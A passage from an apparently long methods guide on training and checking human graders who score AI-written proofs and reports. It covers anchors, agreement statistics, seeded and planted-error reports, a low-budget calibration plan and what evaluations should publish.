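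The results chart on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page shows average scores, which can hide disagreement. If one referee gives a solution 1 for correctness and another gives it −1, the average is 0, the same as for a blank. Organisers who use a scale like this should report the spread of the referees' scores as well as the average.

### Essay graders and the source of the anchors

First Proof's referees had no anchors, so its results do not show whether human anchors would have helped or misled them. None of the studies above compared graders trained on human anchors with graders trained on AI anchors. The closest is the experiment by Popp and colleagues, where using anchors from different school grades changed both essay scores and their rank order, so the source of the anchors plausibly matters. But writing by younger and older children differs mainly in quality, while human and AI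 work may differ more in the kinds of errors.

None of those studies tested trained essay graders on AI-written essays either. Essays would be a harder test of the shortcut than proofs, because essay rubrics partly reward fluency. Fluency should raise an essay's score for command of English but not its score for ideas. The large study of graders in 11 states found that responses with varied sentences and sophisticated vocabulary were harder to score accurately. AI-written essays often have both features, so graders might make more errors on them even without favouring them.

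An essay programme could cheaply test whether graders take fluent writing as a sign of good ideas by adding AI-written essays to its seeded responses. If graders overrate the ideas in fluent AI essays but not in equally fluent human ones, this shortcut is a likely cause. Until there is direct evidence, it is safer to train a panel that will grade AI output on both human and AI anchors. This costs little more than using human anchors alone, and the human anchors still show graders what good work by a person looks like.

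### Valid approaches that no anchor shows

A grader who has seen only human solutions may mistake an unfamiliar approach for an error. In First Proof's second batch, one system solved a problem about random processes differently from the human proof and reached a stronger result along the way. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. Another problem asked for combinatorial objects counted by certain numbers. Three systems found different correct answers, none of which matched the human one, so a grader who only compared them with the human solution would have rejected all three.

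AI proofs can also differ from human ones in how much they spell out. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's Elements with those in Thomas Heath's edition. An AI judge sorted the proofs into four groups:

- those that cited exactly the same earlier results as Heath;
- those that followed the same path in more or less detail;
- those that took a different valid path;
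- those that contained an error.

The AI proofs in the study were very similar to one another and had a style of their own. Some explicitly used basic assumptions that Heath leaves unstated. Two human experts checked every proof that the AI judge had marked wrong, but only a sample of those it had placed in the different-path group, so a few errors may remain in that group.

When an AI proof spells out routine steps, graders trained on human proofs could mistake the extra detail for unusual rigour or a sign of weakness. Some of the top-scoring anchors should therefore take an unexpected route, and some should be tedious but correct. The annotations should explain why neither feature affects the score.

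No set of anchors can include every valid approach, so the most unusual responses should still go to one senior grader, as they do in an olympiad.

### When most outputs deserve the same score

Human anchors cover the range of human work, but one AI system's outputs may fall within a small part of that range. In First Proof's second batch, the referees rejected nine of the ten solutions from Momus, a Princeton system that had technical faults during its run. In October, every solution from the system built on an open-weight model contained major errors, while ProofCouncil was right nine times out of ten.

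This changes how graders' mistakes affect the results, even if the graders are as accurate as before. Suppose a grader gives the right verdict on 90% of correct proofs and 90% of flawed ones. The table shows how 100 proofs would be graded.

| Correct proofs in the set | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 90 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

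When nearly all the proofs are correct, half of the rejections are mistakes, so an organiser evaluating a strong system should have a second specialist read every rejected response. For a weak system, the second specialist should read the accepted responses instead.

The share of correct proofs also affects kappa. If two such graders make independent errors, they agree on 82% of the proofs in either set. But kappa falls from 0.64 in the balanced set to 0.39 in the set with 90 correct proofs, because graders would agree more often by chance in the second set. A low kappa on one strong system's work therefore does not necessarily mean that the graders need retraining.

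On a longer scale, the anchors may be too far apart to help. If nearly every AI report falls between the human anchors for a 3 and a 4, the anchors don't show graders how to tell those reports apart. Graders may invent their own distinctions, or start giving the best reports in the batch a 5 because they stand out from the rest. The panel needs extra examples between those two anchors, including a strong 3 and a weak 4. If graders still can't separate the outputs, the organiser should report that the systems performed about equally well.

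### How quickly AI anchors age

McCaffrey and colleagues warn about changes in responses. These may take years with students, but AI output can change from one evaluation to the next.

First Proof's second and third batches were four months apart. In June, referees flagged citation problems in at least eight of the ten solutions by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In October, they judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and First Proof says that frontier models in general had become substantially better at citing the literature. The problems and the scoring had changed, so these figures do not measure the improvement exactly. But graders trained mainly on June's invented citations might have spent too much time in October looking for more of them and too little time looking for subtler errors.

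Old anchors can still be useful, because evaluations often include weaker systems. The October referees compared the open-weight system with older frontier models and found it generally less capable than the best frontier model of December 2025. A panel that grades both weaker and stronger systems needs examples of old and new errors.

Organisers can limit the work by separating two uses of anchors. Some anchors define what each score means, and these should change slowly so that results remain comparable. Others show graders errors they are likely to meet, and organisers can replace these for each model generation without changing the standard. Human work suits the first use well because it does not go out of date when new models are released. The second requires recent AI output, preferably from a model outside the evaluation, so that graders have not already seen the responses they grade.

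*First Proof Second Batch* has already provided material for such warnings. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned its solutions and referee reports into a set of 16 AI proofs in which experts had marked 24 errors. They also collected 100 human research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Both sets may contain unreported errors, so a panel should check any example before using it as an anchor.

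### An experiment with two sets of anchors

A randomized experiment could show whether human anchors are enough. Graders would train on either human anchors alone or an equal mixture of human and AI anchors, then score the same human and AI responses. Both groups would use the same rubric and train for the same amount of time. The two sets would have the same number of anchors at each score, because otherwise a difference in results could come from one set being larger or clearer.

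The test responses need to vary polish and correctness independently. The organiser could choose 20 human and 20 AI proofs, with five from each source in each of four groups: polished and correct, polished and flawed, clumsy and correct, and clumsy and flawed. Editors who do not judge the mathematics could rate the polish. If graders trained only on human anchors use polish as a shortcut, they should accept too many polished, flawed AI proofs and reject too many clumsy, correct ones. If they make more errors of every kind on AI proofs, those proofs may just be harder to grade.

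The correct scores must come from a separate panel that has not trained on either set of anchors, because otherwise the scores could favour one group of graders. The panel should settle the scores as in range-finding, with as much time as it needs for each proof. Nobody should tell the panel or the graders who wrote the proofs. Graders should guess the author after submitting each score, so the organiser can check whether the results differ when graders recognise AI work.

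The table gives invented results.

| Training | Accuracy on human work | Accuracy on AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Human anchors only | 85% | 70% |
| Mixed anchors | 84% | 80% |

The main result is the extra gain on AI work:

**extra gain = change in accuracy on AI work − change in accuracy on human work**

Each change is the mixed group's accuracy minus the human-only group's, so the extra gain in this example is 10 − (−1), or 11 percentage points. If accuracy had risen by 10 points on both kinds of work, the mixed anchors would have been better training in general but would not have prepared graders for AI output in particular. If both groups had scored 85% on human work and 70% on AI work, AI output would have been harder to grade, but the source of the anchors would have made no difference.

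A third group could train on human anchors and also read a one-page description of common AI errors. If this group did as well as the mixed group, organisers could update that page for each new model instead of finding new anchors.

At accuracies like these, about 25 graders per group would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an extra gain of 10 points. The two groups would grade 2,000 proofs in total, which would take 2,000 hours at an hour per proof but about 330 hours at ten minutes per proof. Short olympiad proofs are therefore a sensible place to start, although graders may be more tempted to rely on polish when a full check takes an hour.

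## A worked calibration plan for hour-long gradings

An essay programme can test a grader on ten responses in under an hour, but a specialist who needs an hour per report would take ten hours. In this invented example, twelve specialists grade 300 AI-written reports on a five-point scale. Two of them grade each report independently, at an hour each, so the live grading takes 600 hours, or 50 per grader. Real evaluations can be larger. For GDPval, where a comparison took over an hour, Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,980 comparisons for each model.

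### The cost of the full routine

Suppose the organiser copies the whole examination sequence. A panel of five reads 40 reports for range-finding. Each grader then studies three anchors, scores four practice reports, takes a qualifying test of eight reports, and later grades five seeded reports mixed into the live work.

| Step | Hours per grader | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 3 | 36 |
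| Practice | 4 | 48 |
| Qualifying test | 8 | 96 |
| Seeded reports | 5 | 60 |
| Range-finding by a panel of five | – | 200 |
| **Total** | | **440** |

This adds 73% to the cost of grading and is still less thorough than the calibration done for examinations. Three anchors cannot illustrate all five scores. With eight reports and a pass mark of six, a grader who is right 80% of the time would fail the test one time in five, and one who is right 60% of the time would pass nearly one time in three. That is a poor use of 96 hours, especially if the organiser has nobody to replace a specialist who fails.

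The organiser can recover some of the range-finding hours by choosing the seeded reports from the 300. The panel's agreed scores can then stand as the final scores, so those reports need no ordinary grading. With 20 reports, this saves 40 hours. Using five of the 12 graders as the panel would save more, but the organiser could not then use the reports those five had discussed to test them or as seeds in their grading.

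### What the seeded reports can show

For a grader who is right 80% of the time, a score on five seeded reports has a standard error of 18 percentage points. That grader will get three or fewer right about one time in four, so the organiser cannot use the score to judge an individual.

Together, the 12 graders score 60 seeded reports. If all 60 are different, the standard error of the graders' overall accuracy is about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 65%. But the range-finding panel read only 40 reports, and anchors, practice and the test use 15 of them. If the panel also drops five because it cannot agree on a score, 20 remain, and each must go to three graders.

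Reusing a report costs some precision, because a hard report is likely to trip up everyone who sees it:

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n × (1 + (k − 1) × r))**

Here p is the panel's accuracy, n is the number of seeded gradings, k is the number of graders who see each seeded report, and r is the share of the variation in accuracy that comes from differences between reports. The table uses an r of 0.22, from the 11-state study of short answers, but r could be higher for long reports.

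| Different seeded reports | Graders per report | Standard error for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 5 points |
| 20 | 3 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 | 10 points |

Twenty seeded reports are enough here, because deciding the scores for another 40 would take the panel 200 more hours and reduce the standard error by only about a point.

Giving every grader the same five seeded reports saves work but makes the panel's measured accuracy less reliable. If every report were either easy for all the graders or too hard for all of them, 60 gradings would measure the panel's accuracy no better than five. One wrong agreed score would lower the measured accuracy from 80% to 64%, compared with 76% if there were 20 seeded reports. Graders who talk to one another might also notice that they had all read the same report. A common set ensures that nobody gets harder reports than anyone else, but five are too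 few for a useful comparison.

Even with 60 different reports, the organiser could detect only severe drift. The difference in accuracy between the first 30 and the last 30 has a standard error of 10 points, so accuracy would have to fall by about 20 points before the organiser could be confident that it had changed.

The organiser can learn more about individual graders from the double grading, which is already paid for. As in the earlier double-grading example, a grader who is right 80% of the time will agree with equally accurate partners on 66% of reports. A grader who is right 60% of the time will agree with those same partners on 52%. Over 50 reports, the standard error is 7 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. On five seeded reports, the gap between the same two graders is little more than one standard error. Someone should still read the disagreements before criticising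 a grader, who may be the only one to have noticed a real flaw.

This works only if partners change. Twelve people can form 66 pairs, so each pair can share four or five reports. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that having separate groups of graders work on isolated batches increased the variance of the results, so an evaluation needed a larger budget to reach statistical significance.

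### Excerpts in place of whole reports

In the time it takes to grade one hour-long report, graders can practise on four 15-minute excerpts. Eight hours of testing could cover 32 excerpts instead of eight reports, which would cut the standard error of a grader's result from 14 to 7 points. The panel would need no more time to agree on the scores, provided that the excerpts make sense on their own.

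*LongEval* (2023) tested a similar shortcut on long summaries, where annotators judged whether each sentence or phrase was faithful to the source. Ranking the summaries by a random half of these judgements gave much the same order as using all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89. However, the standard deviation was 30% to 40% higher, and the method may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. The researchers sampled from completed annotations and compared each half with a full set that included it, so graders who see only an excerpt may do worse.

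Excerpts suit training on a particular decision, such as whether a source supports a claim. At least one practice report should be complete, because excerpts cannot test whether a grader notices that the conclusion contradicts a table ten pages earlier, or that the report never mentions a major risk. Excerpts are also unsafe for live grading, because if a report has one serious error, a random quarter of it will usually not contain that error.

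### Second gradings for hard reports

The organiser could instead have one person grade each report and a second person grade only some of them. Grading all 300 once, then 60 chosen at random and 60 that look difficult a second time, takes 420 hours rather than 600. The random 60 are needed to estimate agreement on the whole set, because agreement on the difficult reports will be lower.

The weakness is that graders often do not know which reports they have misjudged. The judges in Dekoninck and colleagues' study flagged so few proofs as uncertain that most of their disagreements were probably over unflagged proofs. Second gradings should therefore also go to reports where a mistake would matter most, such as those near a pass mark, however confident the first grader was.

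### Reports with planted errors

An expert can measure how many errors a grader misses by planting known errors in a sound report and asking the grader to list every error they find. One hour of grading then yields several observations. Five reports with four errors each give 20 observations, so if a grader finds half of such errors, the standard error of their estimated detection rate is about 11 percentage points. The true standard error is somewhat larger, because a tired or rushed grader may miss several errors in the same report.

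Researchers have tested several kinds of expert with planted errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, three papers with nine major and five minor errors of method in each. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) changed 34 of an AI judge's 120 scores for teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then had 12 people with teaching experience check all 120. They excluded eight of the changed scores as invalid tests and analysed the other 26. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reviews a test by Gertz and colleagues, who put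 common errors, such as confusing left and right, into 200 radiology reports.

| Who checked | What they checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Journal reviewers | Research papers (major errors) | 29% to 33% |
| Primary care doctors | AI-drafted replies to patients | 25% to 35% dealt with adequately |
| People with teaching experience | Scores from an AI judge | 44% |
| Radiologists | Radiology reports | 80% to 89% |

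The doctors' figures are derived from a summary by epocrates, a medical information service, which said that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors sufficiently. The rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 29% of the scores that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. An organiser therefore cannot take a pass mark from these studies. But the journal reviewers' task was the most similar to grading a long report, and they missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

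Graders might do better than journal reviewers, who do not usually have to list every error. But reviewers also differed. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which reviewers found three of nine planted errors on average, and nearly 25% found one or none. If every reviewer had the same one-in-three chance of finding each error, only about 14% would have found so few. Planted errors can therefore help identify weak graders, and for this purpose everyone should get the same reports.

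Short training is unlikely to fix the problem. Schroter's team found that it had only a slight effect, and Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that, in a single trial, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Adding a second grader may help more. If two people each find a third of the errors independently, together they find about 56%.

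The test reports can be modelled on benchmarks for AI reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, with at most four in any copy, and varied them from subtle to blatant. They also gave the reviewers clean copies to measure false alarms. Without clean copies, a grader who objects to everything would appear to be excellent.

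Some of the planted errors should be omissions. The first set of planted errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) was too easy, so Litvak also removed important information from the papers in the next versions. The best AI system then found 71 of 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

AI can also plant many of the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), human checkers judged that 90% of the errors inserted by one model and 97% of those inserted by another were valid scientific errors. An expert must still check each planted error and read the rest of the report, because a grader who finds a real error that nobody planted deserves credit.

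Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers that an AI model produced by querying a database. The checks stopped 70% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The gap may be smaller for human graders, but organisers should not present a detection rate for planted errors as the rate for real ones. Finding an error also doesn't show that a grader knows how many points to deduct for it.

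### Written reasons that a leader can check

Graders can write a few lines explaining each score, naming the errors they found and where. A leader can then check in a few minutes whether a named error is real, without grading the whole report.

The leader should also check that the score follows from the reasons. In *EduPanel*, experts scored the videos and could then revise their scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct, although they had often recognised the planted errors as wrong. Dong and colleagues conclude that people who notice a problem do not necessarily change their scores. A grader may similarly describe a serious flaw and still give the report a 4.

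Comparing a grader's reasons with a second grader's can show errors the first one missed, which can't be seen from the first grader's reasons alone. Suppose grader B lists ten real errors across several reports, and grader A, working independently, lists six of them. A's detection rate is then roughly 60%. This estimate is probably too high, because the errors B found are likely to be easier to find than those both graders missed.

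An AI reviewer can supply a third list. The best system in Litvak's test cost about $0.30 per paper. The leader should see the AI's list only after both graders have submitted their scores. The leader should then check each item, because AI reviewers also report errors that are not there.

### Priorities for a small budget

An organiser who cannot afford 440 hours can do the most useful parts for about 120. The steps are in order of priority.

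| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| 1. Three specialists score eight reports, settle the rubric and annotate three as anchors | 24 |
| 2. Each grader spends an hour on key passages from the anchors, then scores two practice reports | 36 |
| 3. A leader compares both graders' reasons for 120 live reports, at ten minutes each | 20 |
| 4. Each grader checks two reports with planted errors and one clean report | 42 |
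| **Total** | **122** |

The rubric and anchors come first because every later check depends on them. The practice reports reveal misunderstandings while they are still easy to correct, and the organiser should hold a short call to discuss them. Comparing graders' reasons ranks above planting errors because it uses real errors and gradings that the organiser needs anyway.

The last step reuses the three reports left over from the first, and includes six hours for planting and checking the errors. Each grader checks two reports with four errors each, which is too few to rank graders reliably. The results can still show who needs help, since a grader who normally finds half of such errors would have only a 1 in 256 chance of missing all eight.

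This plan leaves out the qualifying test and most of the range-finding. An organiser with more money should next add seeded reports, to measure the panel's accuracy, and add a qualifying test only if replacement graders are available. If the total budget is 600 hours, it is worth giving up 122 of the 300 second gradings to make time for the four steps. Without those steps, the second gradings could show close agreement between graders who misread the rubric in the same way.

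### What to publish

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from papers on language technology. Only 18.7% of the tasks came with any information about training, and 34.1% with released guidelines. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than those that used them to build datasets. For the invented panel, a page or two could cover:

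- the rubric, the anchors and the reasons for their scores;
- how many hours each grader trained, and how many graders the organiser excluded and why;
- the panel's accuracy on seeded reports, if there were any, with the number of different reports and the standard error;
- the share of planted errors that graders found, by type, and their false alarms on the clean report;
- agreement on randomly chosen reports before any discussion, and how the organiser settled disagreements;
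- each grader's scores and dates, under a code instead of a name.

Some reports may be too dangerous to publish, for example if they concern biological weapons. For these, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body.
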